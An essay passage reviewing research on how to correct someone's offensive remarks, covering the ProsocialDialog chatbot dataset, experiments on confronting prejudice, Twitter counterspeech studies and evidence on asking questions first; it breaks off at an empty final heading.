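# Asking questions, showing empathy and proposing alternatives: how to correct a speaker so that they change

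## What the three tactics are and where the advice comes from

People who object to an offensive remark usually want the other person to stop making such remarks. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have studied how the wording of an objection, whether from a person or a chatbot, affects what happens next. A common piece of advice is to ask a question first, show empathy, and suggest something better to say or do. Here, the speaker is the person whose words or conduct are at issue (the user, in a conversation with a chatbot), and the corrector is the person or chatbot that objects.

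Suppose a colleague says of a newly appointed manager, "They only hired her because she's a woman." A listener could reply, "That's sexist, and you shouldn't say it." Psychologists call this confrontation, which means telling a speaker directly that a remark was wrong or prejudiced. The listener could instead start with an elaboration question, which invites the speaker to say more about what they think and why, such as "What makes you think that was the reason?" To show empathy while objecting, the listener could say, "I can see you're disappointed about the job, but I don't think that's fair to her." To propose an alternative, the listener could say, "If you think the other candidate had more experience, say that, and leave her sex out of it."

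The question alone doesn't express an objection yet, and the colleague may take it as an invitation to go on. The proposed alternative is a different way to make the same complaint about the appointment, so the colleague doesn't have to drop it.

*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the three tactics together as guidance for chatbots. The aim is for the user to be receptive, an idea taken from *Conversational receptiveness* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues), which studied wording that shows a willingness to engage with opposing views. For questions, *ProsocialDialog* cites *Tell Me More* (Chen, Minson and Tormala, 2010), which studied people in disagreement, and *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask* (Huang, Yeomans and colleagues, 2017), which studied strangers getting acquainted and people on speed dates. For empathy, it cites *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*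 (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021), an experiment on Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. For alternatives, it cites *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007), a review of how feedback affects learning in classrooms.

Of these, only the Twitter experiment dealt with people who had said something offensive. The classroom evidence is the least similar to that situation. Hattie and Timperley treat feedback as a way to close the gap between a pupil's present performance and a goal, and the last of the three questions they want it to answer is "Where to next?" A pupil has usually accepted the goal, or at least knows there is one, whereas the colleague who made the remark about the new manager may not think anything about it needs to change.

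### How Kim and colleagues made the dataset

Chatbots of the time tended to agree with whatever users told them. When Kim and colleagues tested three language models, including GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020), with the statement "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone", all three condoned it. Developers who wanted to avoid this often had the chatbot change the subject with a stock phrase. Kim and colleagues wanted chatbots to stay on the subject and disagree politely, which required training examples.

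The researchers took their opening situations from three existing English collections. Most (62%) came from Social Chemistry, a set of everyday situations gathered from Reddit, short stories and an advice column. A further 21% came from a collection of prejudiced posts, and the rest from a test of moral judgement. GPT-3 turned the situations into first-person statements where necessary, so that "not getting treatment for my sick child" became "I'm not going to get treatment for my sick child". The researchers left the prejudiced posts unchanged. GPT-3 then wrote a question about each statement, and an answer. For this, the researchers prompted it to play both a "toxically biased chatbot" and a curious one that asks for reasons.

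For the first tactic, asking questions, the researchers wanted the corrector to open with a question that took up the speaker's own words, such as "Why didn't you tell someone about this?" A bare "Why?" shows less attention. Crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, revised these openings, and the results did not always follow the plan. In one published sample, the speaker wants to pull a fire alarm as a prank, and the corrector's first reply is a rebuke with no question.

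Crowdworkers then wrote the corrector's part. Each worker chose or wrote one or two rules of thumb, short statements of a social norm such as "It's bad to intentionally disrupt others," and then wrote feedback that steered the speaker towards the rule. The researchers asked workers to suggest acceptable behaviour kindly, to describe the better results it would bring, and to "show empathy whenever possible". In one example answer, the corrector asked the speaker whether a nice dinner with a parent might be better than refusing to talk. GPT-3 answered the feedback, a worker replied again, and the dialogue ended after at most six utterances. Three workers checked each dialogue for incoherent or harsh lines, and the researchers had 13.9% of the dialogues redone after the first check and 3.5% after the second. The collection holds 58,137 dialogues and about 160,000 different rules of thumb.

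### How they judged the models

Kim and colleagues trained two models on this material. Canary reads a conversation, labels how much caution it calls for and produces relevant rules of thumb. Prost writes the corrector's reply. To evaluate Prost, the researchers drew 400 test dialogues and showed crowdworkers pairs of replies from different models. The crowdworkers picked the better reply, or declared a tie, on five criteria: implying that the speaker should follow social norms, engagement, respect, coherence and overall quality.

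On the overall question, judges preferred Prost to GPT-3 in 75% of cases and GPT-3 to Prost in 11%. Against Instruct GPT-3, a version trained to follow instructions, the figures were 59% and 20%. The models differed least on respect, with ties in about two thirds of the comparisons. The researchers acknowledged that Prost had an advantage because it, unlike the other models, had been trained on dialogues from the same collection as the test.

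Another test used offensive remarks from Reddit, and software classified the replies. For the version of Prost that wrote a rule of thumb before each reply, 39% of replies disagreed with the remark and 5% agreed. For GPT-3, 11% disagreed and 19% agreed. Instruct GPT-3's replies were neutral 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues did not count this as a success because a user can take neutrality for approval.

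Far more capable assistants have since replaced all the systems in the comparison, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a chatbot would reply today. *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2023) treats prosocial dialogue as a separate research topic, with distinct lines of work on detecting problematic remarks, generating rules of thumb and writing replies.

GPT-3 played the offending speaker in the dataset, so none of the dialogues can show a person changing, and a better model would not fix this. In the fire-alarm sample, the speaker gives in at once: "You are right, what the hell am I thinking." In another, the speaker threatens to attack people who kneel during the national anthem, gives a reason when asked for one, and makes another threat after the next reply. Kim and colleagues observed that some conversations calmed down once the speaker accepted the feedback, but GPT-3 had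 generated or a worker had revised every such acceptance. GPT-3 had no reputation to protect or habit to break, and nobody could check the next day whether it had kept its promise. Even when a dialogue opened with a real person's prejudiced post, that person never saw the reply.

The design was reasonable, because no large collection of such conversations between people existed and asking crowdworkers to write abuse could have harmed them. But the evaluation relied on software and the opinions of onlookers, and it did not compare replies with and without each tactic. It therefore offers no evidence that asking a question first, showing empathy or proposing an alternative makes a speaker more likely to stop.

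### Whose norms the corrections express

Correcting a speaker requires some idea of what they should have said, which in this dataset came largely from 212 crowdworkers, all living in the United States or Canada. Among the 85% who answered a survey about themselves, 73% were White, 62% leaned liberal and 62% had no religion. On five-point scales, they rated themselves higher on avoiding conflict (3.63) than on assertiveness (2.79), which may have made their feedback milder than other people's.

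In one of the published dialogues, the speaker wants to cut ties with her grandmother and aunt, and explains that they cut her out of their lives after she had an abortion. The worker chooses the rule that one should try to reconcile family differences, and tells her that "Family should always be there for one another no matter what." The worker says sorry only after she adds that they threw her into the street, and even then advises her to forgive them. The reply follows much of the advice, since it is polite and proposes an alternative, but many readers would say that it corrects the speaker when her relatives needed correcting.

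Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their approach may favour majority opinions over those of marginalised groups, and that the rules of thumb mainly reflect US culture. They left it to later research to find out what happens when a chatbot guides people by rules those people do not share.

### Two meanings of empathy

The advice to show empathy conflates empathy toward the speaker with empathy for the target. Empathy toward the speaker means showing that the corrector understands the speaker's feelings or situation, as in "I can see you're disappointed about the job." Empathy for the target is the speaker's own concern for the people their words hurt, which a correction may try to evoke, as in "Women hear that whenever they get promoted, and it hurts." A corrector can sympathise with the speaker without trying to evoke concern for the target, or the reverse.

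To support ProsocialDialog, a dataset that largely called for empathy with the speaker, Kim and colleagues cited an experiment on empathy with the target of hate speech. In that experiment, Hangartner and colleagues sent messages such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this", and described the aim as humanising the victim. Gemperli's account for the University of Zurich, *Empathy-Based Counter Speech Can Reduce Hate Speech*, also describes empathy with those whom hate speech targets. The crowdworkers who wrote the ProsocialDialog replies were told only to show empathy whenever possible, which most people would take to mean kindness to the person they are talking to. The judges were asked which reply was more "engaged, inquisitive, or empathetic towards the other speaker".

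The two meanings appeared together in an earlier guide to counterspeech, which is any reply to hateful or abusive speech that tries to reduce it without removing it. In *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, Benesch, Ruths and colleagues drew on a study of Twitter that ran from 2014 to 2016. Under the heading "Empathy and Affiliation", they recommended a friendly tone, a bond with the speaker ("I am also a conservative, but…") and a bond with the targeted group ("What you said was hurtful to me as an Asian…"). They added that they had little evidence of long-term change in behaviour.

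Later researchers used different parts of that entry. Hangartner and colleagues, who built on the guide's categories, tested appeals on behalf of the targeted group. *CrowdCounter* (2024), a dataset of replies to hate speech that also draws on the guide, defines the empathy strategy as a friendly tone that calms hostility. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (2022) found nearly thirty papers on language technology that described empathy vaguely or not at all. Anyone who reads that empathy reduces hate speech therefore has to check the messages to know which tactic the researchers tested.

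### What counts as a change

Researchers also mean different things when they report that a tactic worked. The outcomes they measure range from how the speaker feels about the corrector to what the speaker does afterwards.

| Outcome | In the example of the new manager | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the corrector | The colleague thinks well of the person who objected | Ratings, or a wish to meet again, as in the speed dates of Huang and colleagues |
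| Feeling heard | The colleague believes that the corrector understood the complaint | Ratings after a conversation |
| Willingness to go on talking | The colleague would discuss hiring with the corrector again | Stated intentions, sometimes the length of the exchange |
| Stated opinion | The colleague says that she may have earned the job | Survey answers, before and after or against a comparison group |
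| Later behaviour | The colleague stops making such remarks | Deleted posts and new offensive posts, as Hangartner and colleagues counted them |

Success on a low rung does not imply success on a higher one. The colleague may enjoy the conversation, feel that the corrector understood, and still make the same remark at lunch. The reverse can also happen, when a speaker resents the corrector and keeps the opinion but stops voicing it. Some studies measure more than one rung. For example, *Why Do You Feel That Way?*, on elaboration questions in political talk, measured both feeling heard and the intention to hold further discussions. However, its participants watched a recorded conversation, so they were judging questions put to someone else.

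Researchers prefer to test whether a tactic caused an outcome by using random assignment, in which chance decides who receives which reply. Hangartner and colleagues gave each Twitter user a 20% chance of receiving each of three kinds of message and a 40% chance of being in the control group, which received none. J-PAL's *Why Randomize?*, a guide to testing social programmes, explains that if the groups are large enough, they are similar on average at the start, even in traits that nobody can measure. A later difference between them is therefore likely to come from the message. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

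Effects measured on different scales are hard to compare, so researchers often divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the outcome varies. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect of 0.14 SD. In the control group, 5.1% of senders deleted a xenophobic post, compared with 8.7% of those who received a message about the minority's perspective, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. The SD of a yes-or-no outcome is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people with a "yes" outcome, in this case deleting the post. Roughly 7% of all senders did so, which makes the SD about 0.26, and 0.036 divided by 0.26 is about 0.14.

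For outcomes that follow a bell curve, an effect in SDs can also be expressed as a probability. With an effect of 0.2 SD, a person picked at random from the higher-scoring group has a 55.6% chance of outscoring a person picked at random from the other group, according to Graph Paper Diaries' *visualizing effect sizes* (2019). With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

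## Why people resist correction and what direct confrontation achieves

Much of the advice about tact is based on the assumption that people resist when someone corrects them bluntly. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why they might. Researchers have tested this by confronting people in experiments, and the results were better than most people would expect.

### How a correction can provoke resistance

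In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people resist a message when it seems to take away a freedom. He called this urge reactance. Suppose the colleague who complained about the new manager believes that people may say what they like about an appointment. "You shouldn't say it" seems to withdraw that permission. The colleague can try to get it back by repeating the remark, arguing against the correction, or deciding that the corrector is a prig. Researchers long disagreed about how to measure reactance because nobody can observe it directly. Stephen Rains (2013) compared the options in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, and found that measuring anger and counterarguing (thinking up objections to the message) together worked best.

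In *Expecting Prejudice Confrontation to Backfire*, Kroeper (2020) describes experiments by Plant and Devine (2001) in which pressure had this kind of effect. In one, participants imagined that their boss at a food franchise wanted them to hire a Black cashier and hinted at a pay rise. In another, an experimenter urged them to write an essay supporting affirmative action at their university. Some participants worried about looking prejudiced but had little personal wish to avoid prejudice. They resented the pressure but complied while it lasted, which would have made it look successful. Once it ended, they were less likely to hire the Black applicant and more likely to fill in cards opposing affirmative action. However, a boss who wants a particular person hired applies much more pressure than a colleague who objects to a remark.

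A correction can also embarrass people. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson used the word "face" in their politeness theory for the public image that everyone wants to protect. Positive face is the wish for other people's approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. "That's sexist, and you shouldn't say it" threatens both, because it expresses disapproval and gives an order. The speaker may try to save face by denying the charge or attacking the corrector, especially when others are present. Brown and Levinson described ways to reduce the threat, such as stressing common ground, hedging the criticism or only hinting at it.

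Lewis and Yoshimura (2017) tested ways to correct people who had used stereotypes while protecting their image. One corrector admitted to sometimes doing the same thing and added, "I'm sure you didn't mean to." Another only wondered whether "some people would view some of your answers as warmed over", a hint so indirect that the speaker may not notice it. Wood, Persson and colleagues (2025) excluded this hint from their meta-analysis, *Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?*, because it did not clearly confront anyone.

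People may resist even when nobody else is listening. Most people consider themselves fair, so learning that they have just said something unfair is uncomfortable. The psychologist Leon Festinger called this discomfort cognitive dissonance. People can relieve it by behaving differently, but justifying what they have already done is often easier. As Kroeper points out, a speaker can insist that the corrector misunderstood, or can admit the bias and call it harmless or deserved. Some people react far more strongly when someone disputes their good opinion of themselves. Baumeister, Smart and Boden (1996), in *Relation of Threatened Egotism to Violence and Aggression*, concluded that such disputes were the most common source of violence. However, they were reviewing research on aggression and crime, which are very different from an argument at work.

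The same discomfort can also lead to change. The psychologist Margo Monteith and her colleagues proposed that when people notice a gap between how they acted and how they want to act, they feel guilty and think back over what set off the lapse. In the next similar situation, they would then slow down and choose a different response. On this account, pointing out the gap is enough if the speaker accepts that it exists. In early studies, people low in prejudice felt guilty about such lapses, while highly prejudiced people felt angry and frustrated. Monteith and her colleagues therefore expected confrontation to work only on people who already wanted to be unprejudiced.

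### What happened when researchers confronted people

Czopp, Monteith and Mark (2006) invited college students to what was supposedly a study of attitudes to computers. Each student exchanged typed messages with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The student saw a series of photographs, each with a short description, and guessed something about the person pictured. Most of the photographs and descriptions were innocuous, but a few showed a Black man with a sentence such as "This person can be found behind bars", which could describe a bartender as well as a criminal.

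The partner then objected. In one version, the partner told the student, "you said some stereotypical things like criminal, bum, and welfare". In a second round of the task, confronted students gave fewer stereotypical answers than students whose partner had not objected. To the researchers' surprise, this was also true of highly prejudiced students, and they too felt bad about themselves. Czopp and his colleagues suspected that these students were complying with campus norms and would not keep it up for long.

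Kroeper noticed that later experiments also took place where most people disapproved of prejudice, which might have made confrontation look more effective than it is. She first asked 1,591 students to predict how they would react to being confronted. When they thought of settings where people accepted the prejudice, they expected to feel angrier and less guilty, and to be more dismissive of the person confronting them.

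Kroeper then ran two experiments, with 393 and 318 other students, who wrote a story about a day in the life of someone from a particular group. A corrector told some of them that it was bothersome how much they had relied on common stereotypes, and the students then had a chance to revise their stories. Confronted students felt guiltier than the others and removed more stereotypes, even if they believed that most people accepted prejudice against the group. The backlash that students in the first experiment had expected did not occur in these two. The test was easy in one respect, because the students revised the same story they had heard the complaint about, so they knew exactly what to change.

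Wood and colleagues combined 91 results from 36 separate groups of participants and found that confrontation reduced bias by an average of 0.54 standard deviations (SD). At that average, a randomly chosen unconfronted person would show more bias than a randomly chosen confronted person about 65% of the time. Results varied a great deal, and they estimated that the effect in a new study could range from a small increase in bias (0.27 SD) to a very large reduction (1.34 SD).

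The size of the effect depended on what the researchers measured. Use or endorsement of stereotypes fell by 0.71 SD, and intentions to watch for one's own bias rose by 0.41 SD. Prejudiced beliefs, measured with questionnaires on sexism or racism, changed by only 0.06 SD, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Czopp and his colleagues had found less prejudiced attitudes after a confrontation in one experiment, but on average later researchers did not. So a typical confronted person seems to keep their opinions but become more careful about expressing them. This still has some benefit for the people who would otherwise hear the remarks.

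It is less clear how far this carefulness extends beyond the laboratory. More than 40% of the results came from experiments that used the same stereotyping task to prompt the confrontation and to measure its effect, so participants may only have learned what to avoid in that task. For actual behaviour, Wood and colleagues found a reduction of 0.50 SD, but this came from only two studies. One relied on people's own reports, and the other, the only field study in the meta-analysis, tested disapproving replies on Twitter. The participants were also unrepresentative of people in general. Half of the groups had an average age of about 19 or less, most groups were almost entirely White, and all but one came from the United States.

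### How long the change lasts

Most of these experiments measured bias within minutes. Chaney and Sanchez (2018) waited a week and found that confronted participants still used fewer negative stereotypes than others. According to Rutgers University's *Speaking Up Against Bigotry Can Reduce Bad Behavior*, the confronted participants felt bad about what they had done and kept thinking about it. Statistically, this guilt and continued thinking accounted for part of the lasting effect.

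A larger follow-up shows how mild an effective confrontation can be. In *The Breadth of Confrontations as a Prejudice Reduction Strategy* (2020), Chaney, Sanchez and colleagues had 247 White students give their guesses aloud to a White female experimenter. She told about half of them, "I thought some of your answers seemed a little offensive." She mentioned that the man behind bars could be a bartender, and finished with "People shouldn't use stereotypes, you know?" If the student replied, she said "Okay" and moved on.

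Confronted students felt guiltier than the others and more irritated with other people, including the experimenter. On a scale from 1 to 7, guilt and similar feelings averaged 2.42 among confronted students and 2.01 among the others, and irritation averaged 1.79 and 1.12. A week later, 193 of the students did an online version of the task. Confronted students gave stereotypical answers to 21% of the relevant items about Black men, and the others to 33%. For items about Latino men, whom the experimenter had not mentioned, the figures were 24% and 37%. In a second experiment, students confronted over stereotypes of Black people used fewer stereotypes about women soon afterwards, but just as many flattering stereotypes about Asian people.

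Guilt may matter less than the earlier studies suggested. Across three experiments, Chaney and colleagues tested eight times whether feeling bad about oneself explained the drop in stereotyping, and found that it did only once.

In the third experiment, White men recruited online discussed moral dilemmas with what they thought was a stranger but was a computer program with prepared replies. One dilemma concerned a nurse, and the program told some of the men, "I noticed you referred to the nurse as a 'she.'" Most had not, since only 40 of the 151 men in the experiment had written "she" or "her". Chaney and colleagues argued that most would believe they had, and in a separate group of 34 men, 88% remembered describing the nurse as a woman. One to three days later, in what looked like an unrelated study, the confronted men gave stereotypical answers to 53% of the items about Black men, compared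 with 71% for the men who were not confronted.

This result is weaker than it looks because Chaney and colleagues excluded 30 men who thought the conversation was fake. Of these, 24 were in the confronted group, and 20 had complained that the stranger accused them of something they hadn't said. The analysis therefore left out men who rejected the correction but kept similar men in the comparison group. Random assignment can't guarantee that the remaining groups were alike, so the effect may partly reflect differences between them.

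In the newest work on how long the effects last, *From confronted to confronter?* (2025), Chaney, O'Dea and Pereira-Jorge confronted White American undergraduates over stereotypes of Black people. The students again used fewer stereotypes a week later, and were still thinking about their own bias up to a month later. They were also more likely to say they would confront someone else's prejudice in an imagined situation. Evidence beyond a month is scarce. Only six of the studies that Wood and colleagues reviewed measured effects after any delay, and in the Twitter experiment the effect had disappeared after two months.

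### Harsh and mild confrontation

Czopp and his colleagues also varied how hostile the partner was. Any confrontation annoyed students somewhat and made them think less of the partner, and hostile wording made both reactions worse. But students used fewer stereotypes afterwards whether or not the partner had been hostile. In Western Washington University's *Lessons in the Delicate Art of Confronting Offensive Speech*, Czopp contrasts "That's racist!" with "Shouldn't everyone be treated the same?" He explains that people's immediate defensiveness and anger vary, but they usually show less racial bias on later tests.

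Wood and colleagues compared styles of correction across studies. Most people who corrected a remark explained what was wrong with it, and some added something harsher or more personal.

| Style of confrontation | Example | Number of results | Average reduction in bias, in SD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | "Generalizations about what 'all men' or 'all women' are like are sexist" | 62 | 0.60 (0.44 to 0.76) |
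| Argumentative | "People are not going to like you, they may not hire you" | 7 | 0.43 (0.12 to 0.74) |
| Corrector's own hurt | The corrector is bothered by the stereotypes | 10 | 0.35 (−0.18 to 0.88) |
| Other, including kindness to the speaker | "I'm sure you didn't mean to" | 12 | 0.44 (0.19 to 0.69) |

The confidence intervals, the ranges of plausible values for each average, overlap so much that no style is clearly better than another. There were only seven argumentative results, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. The two researchers who sorted the confrontations into styles also often disagreed, mainly about what counted as empathy. They used the word for a corrector expressing personal sadness or hurt, which differs from both empathy toward the speaker and empathy for the target. Most of the results in the empathy row came from the Twitter study, so the low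 average may be due more to Twitter than to the style.

Someone worried about loss of face would probably correct a speaker in private. Private confrontations reduced bias by 0.56 standard deviations on average and public ones by 0.30, but only three studies involved public confrontation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This suggests that mild wording helps mainly by improving how the speaker feels about the corrector, but that is no reason to be rude. A corrector who has to work with the speaker the next day may care a great deal about those feelings, whereas someone who only wants the remarks to stop has less reason to spend time softening the message.

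### What confrontation costs the corrector

The men accused of calling the nurse "she" liked their partner less than the other men did, with an average rating of 3.93 compared with 4.99 on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference was moderately large (0.67 SD), even though it excluded the men who had rejected the accusation outright. But speakers sometimes try to repair the relationship. In an earlier experiment with the same nurse story, which Kroeper describes, confronted men apologised to the corrector and offered compliments.

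Some people are judged more harshly than others for correcting a speaker. Wood and colleagues cite several experiments in which people from the targeted group were more likely than outsiders who objected on their behalf to be seen as overreacting or dismissed as complainers. This may be because members of the group seem to have a personal interest in the matter. In another experiment, people considered women who objected to sexism more biased than men who did so, but also more expert.

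Despite this, members of the targeted group seem to be about as effective as outsiders. Their confrontations reduced bias by 0.56 SD on average, compared with 0.64 SD for outsiders, a difference that is not statistically significant. Since outsiders get about the same result with fewer negative consequences for themselves, Wood and colleagues argue that they should do more of the confronting. None of the studies tested what happens when the person a remark insulted objects to it.

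Automated feedback had a similar effect, at 0.55 SD from 38 results. In these experiments, a computer told participants during a task that their answers showed bias. This is a much smaller intervention than a conversation, and nobody has compared a computer with a human corrector in the same experiment. People often get defensive about such feedback, and some users have found it condescending when a chatbot corrected them.

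Correctors also have to consider what the people targeted by a remark want, which may differ from what the speaker would find easiest to hear. In *What Black People Value When White People Confront Prejudice*, Bak advises White people to be direct, to identify prejudice as prejudice and to avoid questioning. This conflicts with the advice to start with a question. Bak's advice is based on which confrontations Black participants valued most, and the study did not test which ones changed the speaker.

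Staying silent has drawbacks too. Kroeper cites studies in which people who stayed silent about prejudice felt guiltier and more distressed than those who spoke up. Berkebile-Weinberg, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The Anticipated Relational Effects of Confronting Bias (or not) in Interracial Friendships*, asked Asian participants in the United States to imagine a White friend making a biased comment. Those who imagined confronting the friend expected a better friendship than those who imagined letting the comment pass. These expectations may also be wrong, since Kroeper's students had mispredicted how they themselves would react to a confrontation.

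### Plain opinions on German Twitter

In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2025) studied conversations that people had of their own accord, whereas most experiments follow one exchange between strangers. They collected 130,127 discussions, containing about 1.15 million tweets, that began under posts by German news organisations, journalists, bloggers and politicians between 2015 and 2018. Immigration was a bitter subject at the time. One organised group of users supported a party opposed to immigration, and a second formed to counter the first.

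The researchers trained software on examples that people had labelled, then used it to sort tweets by strategy. The "plain opinion" category covered views that were not necessarily well supported but contained no insult. An example is telling a presenter "I am very disappointed about your […] moderation" instead of shouting "Lying media!" Other categories were sarcasm, insults and constructive comments, which included facts, genuine questions and pointing out contradictions. Software also rated how hateful and toxic each tweet was, and its "extremity", meaning how closely it resembled the language of the two organised groups.

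Lasser and colleagues then looked at what followed each kind of tweet. For single replies, they matched similar tweets that had received different kinds of answer and compared what the people who posted them wrote next. They also used statistical models to predict the level of hate in 3,569 longer discussions, and on each of the 1,461 days of the period, from what had come just before. Plain opinions did best overall. People who received one were less likely to write a hateful or toxic tweet next, and discussions and days with more plain opinions also had less hate. The effects on single replies were small, although only about 20% of tweets were hateful to begin with. These effects mostly faded after the next tweet or the same day.

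Toxicity tended to fall after constructive comments, but extremity rose. This category combined questions with facts and accusations of hypocrisy, so the results don't show whether questions helped. Sarcasm was often followed by less hate, particularly when the organised groups were active. Tweets that mentioned the writer's own group or an opposing one were often followed by more hate, even when they were meant to include everyone. The researchers found too few appeals to empathy for the victims of hate to assess their effect.

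These patterns cannot prove that plain opinions caused the improvement, because nobody assigned the replies at random. People may offer a plain opinion when the other person seems willing to talk, and an insult when the exchange is already going badly. In that case, the tweets that followed plain opinions would have been milder whatever the reply. Matching accounts for this only where the researchers measured the relevant differences, and they acknowledged that social norms and events outside Twitter could affect both the replies and the hate. In the comparisons of whole discussions and days, hate could also fall because hateful users left or calmer ones joined, without anyone changing how they wrote. Many of the plain opinions were also ordinary contributions to a political argument, and the people who wrote them may not have been trying to correct anyone.

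## Asking questions before objecting

When a colleague says "They only hired her because she's a woman," an objection gives the colleague something to defend, whereas asking what makes them think so gives them no charge to deny yet. The listener can still object after hearing the answer. Asking first may not make the colleague any more likely to stop making such remarks, though, and researchers who study questions have mostly measured other outcomes.

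### What a question could achieve

A question may show interest in the colleague's view, and people in an argument often don't expect that interest. Collins, Dorison and colleagues (2022) found in *Underestimating Counterparts' Learning Goals Impairs Conflictual Conversations* that people tend to underestimate how much an opponent wants to learn about their position.

A question may also bring out facts that the corrector doesn't know. If the head of department told applicants that the post would go to a woman, the colleague has a complaint about hiring policy, which deserves a different reply. If the colleague was sarcastically repeating what someone else had said, there may be nothing to correct. But people who ask more questions don't always learn more. In one of the chat experiments by Huang and colleagues, people told to ask many questions were not significantly better at guessing their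 partner's tastes than people told to ask few. Among participants given no instructions, those who asked more did guess better, perhaps because people who are interested in someone both ask more and remember more.

Finally, a question may make the colleague think. Someone who has to explain how the panel reached its decision may notice that they don't know. This is the most ambitious reason to ask questions, because it aims to affect the speaker's opinion as well as their mood.

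### Sincere questions and other kinds

Many sentences that end in a question mark do none of this.

| Kind of question | Example | What it asks of the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | "What makes you think that was the reason?" | To say more about the view and the grounds for it |
| Follow-up | "You said the other candidate had more experience. In what?" | To go on with something they have just mentioned |
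| Rhetorical | "Can't a woman just be the best candidate?" | Nothing, because the corrector is making a point |
| Accusatory | "Why do you resent women who get promoted?" | To explain a fault that the question takes for granted |

Elaboration and follow-up questions overlap. Huang and colleagues define follow-up questions as those that take up something the other person has already mentioned, almost always in the previous turn. A corrector therefore has to listen before asking one.

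Tone matters as well as wording. *Why Do You Feel That Way?* lists "Why do you think that?" among Chen, Minson and Tormala's examples of elaboration questions, but a listener who says it sharply, stressing "that", is making an accusation. "Could you tell me more about that?", from the same list, is harder to say in an insulting way.

A rhetorical question, such as Czopp's "Shouldn't everyone be treated the same?", is an objection in the form of a question, so evidence about sincere questions doesn't apply to it. Rhetorical questions may still be useful in an argument. The psychologist Richard Petty and his colleagues found in 1981 that they could make people think harder about a message.

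### A question from an opponent

Chen, Minson and Tormala's research resembles correction more closely than most, because the participants were dealing with someone who disagreed with them. In the first study, people talked online with someone they believed was their opponent in a debate. The opponent asked some participants, but not others, an elaboration question. Those asked the question rated the opponent more favourably, were more willing to interact with that person again, and behaved more receptively themselves.

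These results fall under liking and willingness to keep talking on the ladder of outcomes. The receptive behaviour is encouraging, but it occurred within the same conversation.

The second study found a higher level of change than the first, but in the person preparing the questions. Chen and colleagues had participants listen to a speaker who argued against their view, and told some of them to prepare questions asking the speaker to elaborate. These participants were more open to a conversation with the speaker and thought better of the sort of people who hold that view. They also judged the speaker's conclusions to be more valid, which is a change in stated opinion.

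In a correction, the corrector prepares the questions, so a listener who sincerely wonders why the colleague thinks the manager got the job for being a woman may come to find the claim more plausible. That is welcome if the colleague knows something about the appointment, but less so if the remark was mere prejudice.

### Questions between people getting acquainted

The best-known evidence for asking questions comes from people who weren't arguing. In the first experiment by Huang and colleagues, 199 pairs of strangers exchanged instant messages for 15 minutes to get to know each other. The researchers privately told one person in each pair to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. Those told to ask more asked about ten, and the others about four.

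Partners liked people who asked many questions more than those who asked few, with average ratings of 5.79 and 5.31, a difference of 0.35 SD. In another experiment, with 169 pairs recruited online, researchers told both partners how many questions to ask. The difference was somewhat smaller (0.27 SD) and did not depend on how many questions the partner giving the rating had to ask. The askers did not expect their partners to like them more for asking.

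Only follow-up questions were associated with greater liking. They made up 41% of the questions from both experiments, which research assistants had sorted by type. People who kept changing the subject with a new question, such as "What do you like doing for fun?" after hearing about someone's job at a dry cleaner's, seemed less responsive to their partners. The researchers left rhetorical questions, which made up 2% of the total, out of this analysis.

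Huang and colleagues believe that questions increase liking by conveying responsiveness, meaning understanding, validation and care. The assistants' ratings of responsiveness statistically accounted for part of the effect. But in an earlier draft, they explained the same experiments differently. People wrote more when their partners had to ask many questions, and the researchers argued that these people enjoyed talking about themselves and credited the asker for that enjoyment.

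If people like askers for being responsive, correctors have to show that they understood the answer. But if the main reason is that people enjoy talking, a question could please the colleague just by giving them more time to complain about the manager.

But when 612 other people read the online conversations, they did not like those who asked many questions any more than those who asked few. They slightly preferred the people who had answered many questions, perhaps because the readers had learned more about them. If the same happened in an office, colleagues who overheard the corrector patiently asking questions would think no better of the corrector and might like the person who made the remark more.

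These experiments differ greatly from correction because neither partner was trying to change the other. They measured liking, the outcome furthest from change, and a corrector who gains 0.35 SD of liking by asking a question may lose it with the objection that follows.

### The dispute over the speed dates

Huang and colleagues also analysed recordings of speed dates from an earlier project by other researchers. Each of the 110 daters went on 15 to 19 four-minute dates and said after each one whether they wanted to see the person again. Huang's team trained software on the questions from the chats to recognise follow-up questions, which it did with 87% accuracy.

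People who asked more follow-up questions got more offers of a second date. The researchers estimated that a rate of follow-up questions 8 percentage points higher was associated with about one extra offer in an evening of 20 dates. Asking more questions of other kinds was not associated with more offers.

Avraham Kluger and Thomas Malloy reanalysed the data in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior* (2019). They concluded that wanting a second date is not the same as liking someone, and that asking questions is different from listening. Huang and her co-authors stood by their original findings in *It helps to ask* (2019), replying that Kluger and Malloy had tested the wrong variables, used some methods that did not suit the data, and ignored contrary evidence from all three studies.

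Even without the critique, the original speed-dating results are weak evidence. More attractive people may also happen to ask more questions, so Huang and colleagues controlled for how desirable each dater was overall. In effect, they tested whether the same person did better on dates where they asked more follow-up questions. The estimated benefit shrank to about a third of its previous size and was no longer distinguishable from zero. People varied much less from date to date than they differed from each other, which makes such an effect hard to detect. Still, follow-up questions may be a habit of likeable people and do little for anyone else.

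Kluger and Malloy's point about listening matters more for correcting a speaker, because a count of questions includes those asked by someone who is only waiting to speak.

### Who handled the data

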